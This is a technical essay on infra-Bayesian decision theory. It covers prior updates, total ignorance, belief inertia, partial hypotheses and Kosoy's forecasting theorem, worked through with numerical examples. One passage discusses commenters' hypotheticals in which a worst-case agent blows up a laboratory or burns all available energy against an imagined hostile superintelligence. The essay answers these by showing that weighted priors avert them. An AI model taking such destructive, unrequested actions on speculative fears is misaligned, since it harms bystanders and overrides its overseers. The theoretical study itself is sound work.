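Kosoy and Appel did not intend one large set to hold everything an agent believes. Another commenter on the 2020 posts assumed that the agent would treat anything it did not understand, such as an unfamiliar particle, as an enemy. The reply was that infra-Bayesian agents have a prior over hypotheses, rather than starting out completely uncertain about everything and gradually becoming less so.

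Kosoy and Appel proved a theorem, which they call InfraBayes, about how the weights in such a prior change. Suppose hypothesis hᵢ has weight w(hᵢ), and the agent updates on an observation Z with off-history reward g. The updated mixture is then a mixture of the separately updated hypotheses, with these weights:

new w(hᵢ) = w(hᵢ) × P(hᵢ) / [the sum of w(hⱼ) × P(hⱼ) over all hypotheses]

P(h) = h(1 on Z, g off Z) − h(0 on Z, g off Z)

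This has the form of Bayes' rule, with P(h) in place of the likelihood. P(h) is the probability of the observation relative to g and also the denominator of the update formula for h.

The proof uses the fact that the value of a mixture is the weighted sum of the values of its hypotheses. The numerator of the mixture's update formula is therefore the weighted sum of the hypotheses' numerators. By the update formula for a single hypothesis, each hypothesis's numerator equals P(hᵢ) times the updated value of hᵢ. The mixture's denominator is the weighted sum of the P(hᵢ), and dividing by it gives the new weights.

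For a hypothesis with one member, P(h) is just the probability that this member gave the observation, and the theorem reduces to Bayes' rule. For a credal set, P(h) depends on g:

- If g = 0, P(h) is the lowest probability that any member gave the observation.
- If g = 1, P(h) is 1 minus the lowest probability that any member gave to everything else, which is the highest probability that any member gave the observation.

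A and B gave the observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, so the set of the two has P = 0.01 when g = 0 and P = 0.5 when g = 1. Suppose a second hypothesis contains only C, which gave the observation probability 0.1, and the two hypotheses start with equal weights. C's weight becomes 0.1 / 0.11, or about 0.91, when g = 0, and 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, when g = 1. The same observation therefore raises C's weight or lowers it, depending on g. For this reason, Kosoy and Appel advise against reading P(h) as an ordinary probability when g is not 0. They describe it as a measure of how much is at stake for the agent if the observation occurs, given what the agent would receive otherwise.

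In the reader's case, g makes no difference. One hypothesis contains only E1 and has a weight of 0.9. Another, OPEN END, contains every environment that alternates for 200 steps, whatever it does afterwards, and has a weight of 0.1. Every environment in both hypotheses gave the record probability 1, so the lowest and highest probabilities are both 1, and P = 1 for any g. The weights therefore remain 0.9 and 0.1. As under Bayes' rule, two hypotheses that gave probability 1 to everything the agent has seen keep their original ratio.

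From here on, leave random choices aside, as Kosoy and Appel do. The agent then still bets on E1's bit. OPEN END contains E1 and SWITCH, so both bets have a worst case of 0 there:

- predicting 1 is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- predicting 0 is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0

If the weights were 0.01 and 0.99, the agent would still make the same choice, because that option would be worth 0.01 and the other 0. Tossing a coin would be worth 0.5 if it were an option. A hypothesis doesn't affect a choice between options that are all worth the same under it, however much weight it has.

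This does not happen when a rival is a hypothesis of its own. Suppose SWITCH has a weight of 0.1 and E1 has the other 0.9. Predicting 1 is worth 0.9 and predicting 0 is worth 0.1, so the agent predicts 1. If E1 had a weight of 0.4 and SWITCH 0.6, the agent would predict 0. The 200 bits are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the prior. A reply under the 2020 posts makes the same point about hypotheses that each predict disaster unless the agent takes one particular sequence of actions. The agent follows the hypothesis with the highest weight, as would AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal Bayesian agent.

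So to make the agent bet on E1 rather than SWITCH, someone has to give E1 more weight at the start, for example because SWITCH takes longer to describe. E1 doesn't need extra weight over OPEN END, even though SWITCH is a member of OPEN END, because OPEN END also contains an environment in which a bet on SWITCH loses.

OPEN END does matter if the agent can refuse to bet. Suppose it can take a certain payment of 0.92 instead. Betting on E1's bit is worth 0.9, so the agent takes the payment. A Bayesian who replaced OPEN END with a fair coin would value the bet at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and accept it. The exact weights matter here, although they didn't matter for the choice between the two predictions. With a weight of only 0.01 on E1, the infra-Bayesian agent would prefer any certain payment above 0.01 to the bet.

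The agent needs no weights if the aim is low regret on each hypothesis separately, as in the definition of learnability. Under OPEN END, an agent that doesn't randomise can guarantee no more than 0 on the next bet, so neither prediction has any regret there. Predicting 1 has no regret under E1 either, so the agent can predict 1 without a prior. An agent that can toss a coin can guarantee 0.5 under OPEN END, so predicting 1 would give it a regret of 0.5 there. If SWITCH is a separate hypothesis, either prediction has a regret of 1 under one of E1 and SWITCH, so low regret on both is impossible for a single bet. Over a thousand bets, the problem nearly disappears, because the agent learns from bit 201 which of the two is true, and one wrong guess adds only 0.001 to the average regret per bet.

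### Testing by acting differently

Unlike the other rivals, E3 is one the agent can check straight away. E1 gives a 1 at step 201 whichever button the agent presses. E3 gives a 1 if the agent presses right, as it has at every odd step so far, and a 0 if it presses left.

The mixture theorem above takes the probabilities of observations as given, but here they depend on what the agent does. The third post in Kosoy and Appel's sequence, *belief functions and decision theory*, extends the theorem to this case. Each hypothesis now assigns a set of weighted pairs to each policy, instead of being a single set. Updating on a history requires first fixing what the agent does in every situation except those that follow the history. P(h) is the difference between two worst-case values. In the first, the agent receives 1 after the history and continues with the policy that maximizes this value, and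 in the second, it receives 0 after the history. In both, it receives g everywhere else. The new weights are again proportional to the old weights times P(h), provided the agent's future rewards still matter under at least one of the updated hypotheses.

For a single environment, P(h) is the ordinary probability of the observations given the agent's actions. Suppose E1 and E3 are separate hypotheses, each with a weight of 0.5. If the agent presses right at step 201, both predict a 1 with certainty, and the weights stay at 0.5. If it presses left, E1 predicts a 1 and E3 predicts a 0, so whichever bit appears, one of them has P = 0 and loses all its weight.

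But the agent may have no reason to press left at an odd step. If it earns rewards only for correct predictions, it can keep pressing right at odd steps and left at even steps, and predict the usual pattern. Whether it uses weights or puts E1 and E3 in one set, it will be right every time in both environments, so it would gain nothing by finding out which one is real.

To give the agent a reason, let a correct prediction pay 0.9 and let pressing left pay an extra 0.1. Suppose that 100 steps remain, from 201 to 300. An agent that sticks to its old pattern earns 0.9 at each of the 50 odd steps and 1 at each of the 50 even steps, for a total of 95 in either environment. An agent that tests presses left at step 201 and predicts a 1. It earns 1 there in E1 and 0.1 in E3. From then on, it knows which environment it is in, so it can press left every time and still predict every bit correctly:

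| | Total in E1 | Total in E3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the old pattern | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Test at step 201 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

With E1 and E3 in one set, the worst-case rule therefore favours the test if enough steps remain. In the worst case, the test loses 0.8 at step 201 and gains 0.1 at each later odd step, so at least nine later odd steps must remain for the gains to exceed the loss. With equal weights on E1 and E3, the expected loss is only 0.35, and four later odd steps are enough. With a weight of 0.9 on E1, pressing left is worth 0.91 at step 201, slightly more than the 0.9 from pressing right, so the agent would press left even if no steps remained. The prior therefore affects how willing the agent is to test, as well as what it believes before the test.

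No such test exists for E2. E1 and E2 give the same bits through step 200 whatever the agent does, so the agent can only wait, and it has to bet on bit 201 before seeing any difference between them. If E2 is a fair coin from step 201 on, each further bit that fits the pattern halves E2's weight relative to E1's. If the two start with equal weights, E1 has 1,024 times E2's weight after ten such bits. But an environment that departs from the pattern at step 1,000 would still be tied with E1 after those ten bits, and the agent could not test it before step 1,000.

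Discounting limits how much this matters to an agent at the start. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rewards after step 200 can contribute at most γ²⁰⁰. For γ = 0.99 that is about 0.13, so a policy's value can differ by at most that much between E1 and E2. For γ = 0.999, the limit is 0.82. But once the agent reaches step 200, the only rewards left are the ones that differ between E1 and E2.

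Even when a test exists, it may be too dangerous to try. Suppose that in a variant of E3, pressing left at an odd step ends all rewards from that step on. The test still earns 100 in E1 but earns nothing in the variant, so an agent that follows the worst-case rule keeps its old pattern, which guarantees 95. If it weighted the two environments instead, it would test only if E1's weight were above 0.95. An agent that never tests loses an average of 0.05 per step for as long as it runs if E1 is real, while an agent that tests even once loses all remaining rewards if the variant is real. No family of policies can make the regret vanish in both environments, so they do not form a learnable class.

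*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* says that how agents should act when there may be traps is a big open question for both classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism. It treats this question as separate from the problems infra-Bayesianism tries to solve, and considers only learnable classes. It also acknowledges that this seriously limits the theory as an account of agents in the real world, where an action can be fatal.

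## The hypothesis that anything can happen

Every member of OPEN END alternates for 200 steps, so the hypothesis could still turn out to be false. Total ignorance, the hypothesis that contains every environment, can't be false. For any reward function f, one of its members leads with certainty to the outcome where f is lowest. Its worst-case value is therefore

h(f) = the lowest value of f

A cautious designer might give an agent the hypothesis that anything can happen, in case all its other hypotheses are wrong. Kosoy and Appel's published definitions determine how the agent would then behave. The calculations here are derived from those definitions rather than quoted from their posts.

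### Updating total ignorance

Suppose the agent observes Z, and would have received a fixed reward c if it had seen anything else. The update formula needs three worst-case values:

- With f on Z and c elsewhere, the value is c or the lowest f on Z, whichever is smaller.
- With 0 on Z and c elsewhere, it is 0.
- With 1 on Z and c elsewhere, it is c.

Putting these into the formula gives

(h | c, Z)(f) = min(lowest f on Z, c) / c

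If c = 1, the result is the lowest value of f on Z, so the agent is still totally ignorant about the outcomes that remain. If c = 0, the formula is undefined because it divides 0 by 0. If c = 0.5, an option that guarantees 0.2 is worth 0.4, and every option that guarantees at least 0.5 is worth 1. The agent doesn't care whether it is guaranteed 0.5 or 0.9 because some environments never produce Z, so before the observation it could not count on more than 0.5, whatever it planned to do after Z.

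More observations don't help. Updating on them one at a time, with the same off-history reward, gives the same result as updating once on all of them, so the formula stays the same and only Z shrinks. After a thousand heads, a bet on heads still has a worst case of 0, because one environment in the hypothesis produces a thousand heads and then tails. The whole record has probability 1 in that environment, so even a rule that kept only the best-fitting environments would keep it.

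The reward for other observations need not be constant. Under total ignorance, only the lowest value of a reward function matters, so in general c is the lowest reward among the outcomes that the observation ruled out. If any of those outcomes would have given zero reward, the update fails.

For example, suppose an agent guesses ten coin flips and earns 0.1 for each correct guess. Its first guess is heads, and the coin lands heads. Every outcome this rules out begins with a wrong guess, and in one of them the other nine guesses are wrong too. So c = 0, and the update fails after one flip. If the first guess had been wrong, every outcome ruled out would have begun with a correct guess, and c would have been 0.1.

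### Its weight beside a fair coin

A failed update does no harm if the agent has other hypotheses, since the mixture theorem multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its P before rescaling. For total ignorance, P is the third value in the list minus the second, which is c. For a fair coin, the P of any particular record of n flips is 2⁻ⁿ. If the two hypotheses start with equal weights, the weight of total ignorance becomes c / (c + 2⁻ⁿ):

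| Flips seen | c = 0 | c = 0.001 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.506 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

Before rescaling, the first flip multiplies the weight of total ignorance by c and later flips don't change it, while every flip halves the weight of the fair-coin hypothesis. If c = 0, total ignorance is therefore eliminated at the first flip. Otherwise, it eventually outweighs the fair-coin hypothesis, even if the coin really is fair.

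A hypothesis that predicted every flip with certainty has P = 1, so it does better than the coin hypothesis. Total ignorance does as well as this hypothesis if c = 1 and worse if c is lower. But if c = 1, no hypothesis can do better than total ignorance, because P is never above 1.

The weights become so lopsided because they reflect how much the agent's plan for the observed record can affect its reward under each hypothesis. Under the coin hypothesis, any given record of ten flips had a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the plan for that record hardly affected the expected reward. Under total ignorance with c = 1, every other record guarantees the full reward, so the agent can lose reward only after this one.

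### When the weight affects a choice

Like OPEN END, total ignorance doesn't affect a choice between two bets on the next flip, even with a weight of 0.999, because both bets have a worst case of 0 under total ignorance.

The hypothesis that anything can happen can affect the agent's choice when a guaranteed payment is available. Suppose that after ten flips with c = 1, the agent can either take 0.01 for certain or make a bet that pays 1 if the next flip is heads. The bet is worth 0.5 under the coin hypothesis, but that hypothesis has a weight of only about 0.001, so the bet is worth about 0.0005 overall. The guaranteed payment is worth 0.01 under both hypotheses, so the agent takes it. With c = 0, only the coin hypothesis would be left, and the agent would bet.

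A commenter on the 2020 posts raised a similar issue with the example of an agent that plays slot machines in a world where a meteor might come through the ceiling at any time. The commenter wanted the agent to ignore the meteor. The reply suggested giving 95% of the weight to the game working normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen. In the worst case of the second hypothesis, the agent dies whichever machine it plays, so the hypothesis doesn't affect its choice. A meteor that made everything wonderful for ever wouldn't affect the choice either, because the outcome would again be the same for every machine.

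The commenter objected that some actions, such as "saying tearful goodbyes", might keep their value even if the meteor came, so a worst-case agent would spend a lot of its time on goodbyes. The reply was that this would indeed happen if the agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the meteor was coming, but that weights prevent it.

Suppose that playing is worth 0.8 in the normal game and 0 if the meteor comes, while saying goodbye is worth 0.1 in the normal game and 0.05 if the meteor comes. If both possibilities are in one set, the worst case is 0 for playing and 0.05 for saying goodbye, so the agent says goodbye. If the normal game instead has a weight of 0.95 and the meteor 0.05, the weighted value is 0.76 for playing and about 0.10 for saying goodbye, so the agent plays. The reply allowed for precautions that barely reduce the value of playing, such as the agent calling its parents.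 If a call lowers the value of playing from 0.8 to 0.799 but is worth 0.04 if the meteor comes, the weighted total rises from 0.760 to 0.761.

However, the 5% weight can change as the agent makes observations. If the second hypothesis is total ignorance and the normal game involves ten fair coin flips, then after those flips the weight of total ignorance is 0.98 if c = 1 and 0 if c = 0. In practice, c = 0 is probably more common, because it holds whenever at least one ruled-out outcome has no reward.

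### Belief inertia

Statisticians knew long before 2020 that total ignorance prevents learning. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, credit the general result to Peter Walley, who published it in 1991. An agent that starts with every possible prior and conditions each one on the data remains maximally uncertain about whatever the data do not settle. The infra-Bayesian rule gives the same result when c = 1.

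Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and it also affects smaller sets. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* adapts an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which an agent knows that a coin's bias is fixed but not what it is. The agent's set contains every prior over the bias. After the agent sees 500 heads in 1,000 flips, each prior has moved towards one half, but some were so lopsided at the start that they have barely moved. For any number between 0 and 1, some prior in the set still gives heads on the next flip that probability. Joyce accepts this result because someone who knows nothing about the bias also has no settled view about what to learn from the flips.

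Joyce also mentioned a possible remedy, though he did not endorse it. The agent could exclude priors that rule out a whole range of biases, and could require the initial probability of heads to lie within some interval, such as 0.1 to 0.9. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. A formula from Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, helps to show why. For a common family of priors,

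probability of heads = (γλ + heads seen) / (λ + flips seen)

Here γ is the initial probability of heads, and a larger λ means that new data changes this probability less. The agent behaves as if it had already seen λ flips, a fraction γ of them heads. With γ = 0.875 and λ = 4,000, seeing 500 heads in 1,000 flips lowers the probability only to 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.8. Other choices of γ and λ give every other value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the interval never gets narrower.

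Vallinder suggests that learning would be possible if there were a limit on the ratio of imagined heads to imagined tails. This can't be right, because the stubborn prior in the example has a ratio of only 7 to 1, and a limit of 9 to 1 would still allow every value between 0.1 and 0.9. A limit on λ does work. If λ is 10 for every prior in the set, all the probabilities after the 1,000 flips lie between 500 / 1,010 and 510 / 1,010, or about 0.495 and 0.505. This set is an example of near-ignorance. At the start, the agent's probability for heads on the next flip can be anything between 0 and 1, but some other probabilities already have narrower ranges. For example, the probability of one head and one tail in the next two flips can't be above one half.

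Piatti and colleagues show that even this kind of learning fails if observations can be wrong. In their example, doctors want to know what proportion of a population is ill, using a test with known rates of false positives and false negatives. If both rates are above zero, however small, no number of tests narrows the range of probabilities that the next person is ill. This happens because some of the priors are almost certain from the start.

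As a simplified example, suppose one prior gives probability 0.999999 to nobody being ill and 0.000001 to everybody being ill, and the test is wrong 1% of the time. A positive result is 99 times as likely if everybody is ill, but it raises the probability that everybody is ill to only about 0.0001. More positive results would eventually make "everybody is ill" the more probable hypothesis under this prior, but the set also contains priors that are even closer to certain that nobody is ill. With a perfect test, a single positive result would refute "nobody is ill" under all of them.

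Early experiments by Piatti and colleagues suggested that learning becomes possible again if the set excludes priors within some small distance of certainty, but they had no principled way to choose that distance. They also note that statisticians have used near-ignorance successfully by treating their observations as perfect, but they do not explain this conflict between theory and practice.

### The unknown coin with off-history values

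The infra-Bayesian rule can learn about the unknown coin even when conditioning every prior cannot. Let the hypothesis contain every coin with a fixed bias p, and let L(p) be the probability that such a coin gives the record. If the agent would have received 1 after any other record, the update formula makes a bet on heads worth

1 − [highest value of L(p) × (1 − p)] / [highest value of L(p)]

After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, a bet on heads and a bet on tails are each worth just under 0.5. After 600 heads, they are worth about 0.6 and 0.4. Adding all the stubborn priors to the set would not change these values, because each prior is an average over coins and so can't have a lower value than the worst coin. A coin with a bias of 0.01 can't determine the worst case, because it gave the record almost no probability and so nearly all of its value is off-history reward.

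If the agent would have received nothing after other records, it no longer learns from the flips. Suppose the set contains only coins with biases from 0.01 to 0.99, since including 0 or 1 would make the update fail. Before any flips, bets on heads and on tails each have a worst case of 0.01. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, both are still worth 0.01, because the coins that fit the record worst now determine the value. Belief inertia here therefore depends on the rewards the agent would have received after other records, as well as on the set it starts with.

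No choice of c lets an agent that starts from total ignorance learn in this way. A reply under the 2020 posts compared two hypotheses about a coin. In the first, an adversary chooses a fixed bias at the start, so past flips are a guide to future ones, and an agent that bets according to the observed frequencies will do well in the long run. In the second, the adversary can choose a new bias for each flip, and no strategy helps. The second hypothesis amounts to total ignorance about the coin because it allows every sequence of flips, including those that match the record so far and then make the agent's bets lose.

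### Defences of imprecise starting points

Vallinder argues that belief inertia affects much more than coin tosses if an agent must start with every prior that is compatible with having no evidence. Such an agent would remain as uncertain as possible about any claim that its evidence neither proves nor refutes. Vallinder sees two promising ways out. Agents could have some freedom to choose a smaller starting set, or they could attach weights to the members of the set and change them as evidence comes in. Kosoy and Appel put their prior on whole sets. Within a set, their update also scales each member's measure by the probability of the observation under that member. But these scales are not probabilities that a member is true, and the agent still takes the worst case over the members instead of averaging them.

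Bradley defends imprecise probabilities by distinguishing complete ignorance from structured ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about two claims, not even what they are about, has no reason to treat one as evidence about the other. In this case, Bradley calls inertia "not a bug, it's a feature". The set of all priors includes some under which every head makes tails almost certain on the next flip, and an agent that takes those priors seriously is in the same position as a sceptic about induction. But people usually know more than this, for instance that they are watching repeated flips of one coin, and that knowledge justifies excluding such priors.

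Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes to solve belief inertia with requirements on the set of priors as a whole rather than on each member. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* (2024) argues that an older system by the philosopher Henry Kyburg avoids inertia in a very broad range of circumstances, but grants that updating a set of priors may often be easier to compute.

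### Whether the agent treats the unknown as an enemy

The reader of the 2020 posts who expected the agent to treat an unfamiliar particle as an enemy described a scenario in which researchers run an experiment on the particle and process the data on a badly programmed, insecure computer. The agent can't predict the data, so in the worst case the data contain an attack that leaves the computer running a hostile superintelligence. The agent might respond by blowing up the laboratory.

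Kosoy's reply that the agent has a prior over hypotheses applies here too. Blowing up the laboratory may look good under a hypothesis in which the particle can do anything, but it looks terrible under one in which the particle behaves like others, and the agent takes both into account. Another commenter pointed out that in the worst case you have a stroke in the next few seconds, yet nobody plans their life around that. The reply was that one of the agent's hypotheses can include an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. An agent that learns this hypothesis can plan accordingly.

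The first reader had also claimed that the agent would see an adversary behind pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates by a fixed rule but which look random. Kosoy answered that, by definition, no efficient algorithm can tell such numbers from random ones. An infra-Bayesian agent with limited computing power therefore can't either.

The reader accepted that a broad enough hypothesis has no effect on the agent's actions. They worried about hypotheses that are narrow enough for the agent to have a chance of winning, but broad enough to make it use resources fighting an imaginary opponent. In another commenter's example, a hidden superintelligence needs energy to do harm, so the agent could protect itself by burning all the energy it can find.

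The reply to this commenter compared that hypothesis with one in which the world behaves normally. Suppose that burning the energy gives the agent 0.3 in either world, while carrying on as usual gives it 1 in the normal world and 0 in the hostile one. If the agent puts both worlds in one set, it burns the energy, because this guarantees 0.3. If it assigns them weights instead, it carries on as usual if the normal world's weight is above 0.3. The reply added that the best plan would probably be to act normally at first and start burning energy only if things began to go badly.

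## A list of partial regularities

Total ignorance can't be false, so it gives an agent nothing to rely on. A useful hypothesis has to rule something out, but it doesn't have to describe the whole world. For example, the hypothesis EVEN ZEROS says that every even-numbered bit is 0, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. E1 is a member because it gives a 0 at every even step.

### Testing a world the agent can't model

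The agent can store EVEN ZEROS as one short rule, however complicated the true environment is. It can test this rule at every even step, but no odd bit can refute it. If a 1 appears at an even step, no member of the set could have produced it. P, the number that multiplies a hypothesis's weight in an update, is then 0 for any g, and EVEN ZEROS is eliminated.

If the hypothesis is true, an agent that earns 1 for each correct prediction can be sure of earning at least 50 from the next 100 bits by predicting 0 at every even step. Under total ignorance, an agent that doesn't randomise can't be sure of earning anything. Kosoy explained in a comment that a credal set provides a lower bound on expected reward if the true distribution is in the set, but no guarantee otherwise.

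Learning theorists have studied similar hypotheses for the task of labelling inputs. Kosoy and Pathak mention work on "partial concept classes", in which a hypothesis may answer "don't know" for some inputs. They consider a framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David more closely related. In that framework, a hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels for each input, and the standard for the learner is the same as in infra-Bayesian regret.

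### Forecasts that converge to every true hypothesis

Three years before the first infra-Bayesian posts, Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proved that one forecaster can learn every true regularity on a countable list. The setting has no actions or rewards. After each observation, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over all the infinite sequences that begin with the observations so far. An incomplete model is a convex set of such distributions. Besides a rule that each odd-numbered observation repeats the one before it, the paper gives these examples:

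- Observations are numbers from 0 to 3, and the next one is odd.
- There are three possible observations, and each always has a probability of at least 0.1. This describes any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

The theorem says that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster with the following property. Take any set M on the list and any distribution μ in M. If μ generates the observations, then with probability 1

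distance between the forecast after n observations and Mₙ → 0 as n → ∞

Mₙ is the set that M becomes after n observations. When there are finitely many possible observations, we can obtain Mₙ by conditioning every member of M that gave the observed record a positive probability on that record, then adding the limits of the results.

If several sets on the list contain the truth, the forecasts converge to all of them. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance which sets these are. The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the observations in response to the forecasts, as long as the adversary obeys the true model. Kosoy therefore places the setting between the realizable case, where the true distribution is on the list, and the unrealizable case, where the truth can be anything.

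If EVEN ZEROS is on the list and true, the forecast probability that the next even bit is 0 tends to 1. The same holds for any even bit a fixed number of steps ahead. The forecasts for the odd bits can be anything, unless another true hypothesis on the list restricts them.

The distance in the theorem is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, under which two forecasts are close if they give similar expected values to every bounded quantity that changes little between nearby sequences. In one of Kosoy's examples, two continuations are at distance 1 if they first differ at the next observation, and each further step of agreement halves the distance. If they first differ twenty steps later, their distance is about a millionth. The choice of scale determines how far ahead the forecasts have to be reliable. Ordinary Bayesian learning gives a stronger guarantee when the true distribution is on the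 list, because the forecasts then become reliable arbitrarily far ahead.

### The bets behind the theorem

Kosoy proves the theorem by treating a forecast as a list of prices. Gamblers, which are rules for placing bets, bet against the forecaster at these prices. If the forecast is right, every bet has an expected gain of 0. The argument goes as follows:

1. Each set on the list gets a series of gamblers with tolerances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A gambler bets only when the forecast is further from its set than its tolerance. It chooses a bet that has a positive expected gain under every member of the set, which is possible because the set is convex.
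2. Kosoy limits how much each gambler can lose, multiplies its bets by a positive weight, and adds up all the bets.
3. After each observation, the forecaster chooses a forecast at which the combined bet can't make a profit, whatever happens next. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists.
4. The gamblers can't make a profit together, and their total losses are limited, so no single gambler can win an unlimited amount. But if the truth lies in M and the forecasts keep straying well beyond a gambler's tolerance, M's gambler wins an unlimited amount with probability 1. The forecasts must therefore end up as close to M as any tolerance requires.

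A simplified version with two gamblers shows how the prices arise. Let p be the forecast probability that the next even bit is 0. Gambler A represents EVEN ZEROS and buys 1 − p tickets that each cost p and pay 1 if the bit is 0. Gambler B always bets on 1 and buys p tickets that each cost 1 − p and pay 1 if the bit is 1. Both start with 1 unit of money. A's bets have weight 1 and B's have weight 1/4.

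The combined tickets pay 1 − p if the bit is 0 and p/4 if it is 1. These payments are equal at p = 0.8, so the gamblers can't make a combined profit there. If the bit is 0, A gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and B loses 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and these cancel out when weighted. After six such bits, B has 0.04 left and has to bet less, so the forecast rises to 0.9 for the seventh even bit. B then loses the rest of its money, and the forecast is 1 from the eighth even bit on.

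If A has weight 1/4 and B has weight 1, the forecast is 0.2 for the first six even bits, 0.6 for the seventh and 1 after that. The weights greatly affect the early forecasts, but the forecasts converge to the same value.

The weights 1 and 1/4 are the first two in Kosoy's proof, where the gambler in position k on the list has weight 1/k². These weights add up to about 1.64, so they aren't probabilities, and the forecaster never updates them by Bayes' rule. They keep the total possible loss finite. The proof needs a countable list for this step, because uncountably many positive weights always have an infinite sum. The theorem doesn't mention a prior, but its proof puts the hypotheses in an order and gives the earlier ones more influence on the first forecasts.

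### What the countable list resolves

The reader who proposed the three environments later thought they had been confused because they missed that the theory uses a specific countable family of properties. They took these properties to be discrete, so the agent would not have to tell apart hypotheses with nearly identical predictions.

With the list, an agent can learn about a world it can't describe. Suppose E2's uncomputable process affects only the odd bits after step 200, and the even bits stay 0. Kosoy's forecaster needs only EVEN ZEROS on its list to learn to predict the even bits, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would need a hypothesis that describes the process.

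But the list doesn't settle the tie at bit 201. E1 and SWITCH can each go on the list as a hypothesis with one member. Both predicted all 200 bits, so their gamblers have had no reason to bet against each other. If they now bet on the next bit as A and B did, with weights of 1 for E1 and 1/4 for SWITCH, the forecast gives E1's bit a probability of 0.8. With the weights swapped, the probability is 0.2. A forecaster with either set of weights satisfies the theorem, because the theorem only describes the limit and bit 201 will show whether E1 or SWITCH is wrong. Before then, the forecast favours E1 only if E1 has the larger weight, as with a prior.

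A countable list can also contain infinitely many hypotheses arbitrarily close to E1, so its hypotheses need not be discrete.

### Updating a vague and a sharp hypothesis

An odd bit can't make Kosoy's forecaster lose EVEN ZEROS. The forecaster leaves out the members of the set that gave that bit probability 0 and conditions the others. The infra-Bayesian update keeps all members, so it gives a different result. The numbers below follow from the definitions in Kosoy and Appel's posts but don't appear there.

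Suppose the agent sees the bits 1, 0, 1, 0 and would have received a constant reward c after any other record. To find P for EVEN ZEROS, compare two worst cases:

- If the agent receives 1 after this record and c otherwise, the worst case is c. It comes from an environment that starts with a 0.
- If the agent receives 0 after this record and c otherwise, the worst case is 0. It comes from E1, among others.

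So P = c, as for total ignorance. If c = 0, EVEN ZEROS loses all its weight at the first bit, although it is true. E1 as a separate hypothesis has P = 1, because it assigned probability 1 to the record. Its weight relative to EVEN ZEROS therefore grows by a factor of 1/c. If the two start with equal weights and c = 0.5, the factor is 2, and the new weights are 2/3 for E1 and 1/3 for EVEN ZEROS.

This gain happens only once. After the first bit, the update rescales all values so that a guaranteed reward of c counts as 1. So at the third bit, the off-history reward c is already worth 1 under EVEN ZEROS, and P is 1 − 0 = 1. The even bits don't change the ratio either, since both hypotheses predicted them with certainty. Successive updates with the same g combine into a single update, so the ratio must be the same after 200 bits as after one.

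A Bayesian might use fair coin flips for the odd bits instead of leaving them open. E1 would then gain a factor of 2 at every odd bit:

| Bits seen | E1's gain, c = 1 | E1's gain, c = 0.5 | E1's gain, c = 0.01 | E1's gain over fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 200 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ |

The long record is overwhelming evidence against the coin flips, but it doesn't count against EVEN ZEROS in the same way, because E1 is one of the environments EVEN ZEROS allows.

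The value c = 0.5 arises naturally in a prediction game. The agent predicts 200 bits, always following E1's pattern, and earns 1/200 for each correct prediction. Under EVEN ZEROS, it gets all the even bits right, so its total is at least 0.5 whatever the odd bits are. The total is exactly 0.5 if every bit is 0, which the first observation rules out. The reward after other records is no longer constant, but only its lowest value matters, so P = 0.5.

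Total ignorance loses all its weight at the first bit of this game, as it did with the ten coin flips. A hypothesis that constrains only every tenth bit, to be 0, guarantees a tenth of the reward, so E1's weight grows by a factor of 10 relative to it. So in this game, a vague hypothesis keeps more of its weight if it guarantees the agent more reward.

### Why the two hypotheses have to stay separate

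Since E1 belongs to EVEN ZEROS, adding it to that set in what Aryal and colleagues call a Knightian mixture has no effect. The union is still EVEN ZEROS, so the agent loses E1's prediction that the odd bits are 1.

The two work well together as separate, weighted hypotheses. At even steps, 0 is the better prediction under both. At odd steps, either prediction has a worst case of 0 under EVEN ZEROS, so E1 determines the choice and the agent predicts 1. If bit 201 then turns out to be 0, E1 loses all its weight. As long as c was above 0, the agent can still use EVEN ZEROS to predict the even bits correctly, whereas an agent that started with only E1 would have no hypothesis left.

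If the bits follow E1's pattern forever, the agent can't find out whether the odd bits could have been different. Kosoy and Pathak similarly point out that their learning algorithm can't identify the true hypothesis if an adversary uses only part of the freedom that hypothesis allows. This does no harm, because the learner doesn't need to know about possibilities that the adversary never uses.

### Acting on a partial hypothesis

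The 2017 theorem is about forecasts, which risk no reward, but an agent may have to risk some reward to find out whether a sharper hypothesis is true. One commenter on the 2020 posts described a sequence in which another agent picks the odd-numbered bits and seems to prefer 1 slightly. The commenter worried that an agent with Knightian uncertainty about these bits would never bet on them. The reply was that the agent can have a second hypothesis that makes more specific predictions about the odd-numbered bits. The agent would probably bet on them occasionally and stop if it kept losing.

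To make this strategy precise, let LEAN be a second hypothesis, under which the even bits are 0 and each odd bit is 1 with a probability of at least 0.6, whatever came before. Each bet on an odd bit wins or loses 1, and the agent may decline to bet. Under LEAN, betting on 1 every time guarantees an expected gain of at least 0.2 per bet. Under EVEN ZEROS, the agent can guarantee no more than 0, which it gets by declining.

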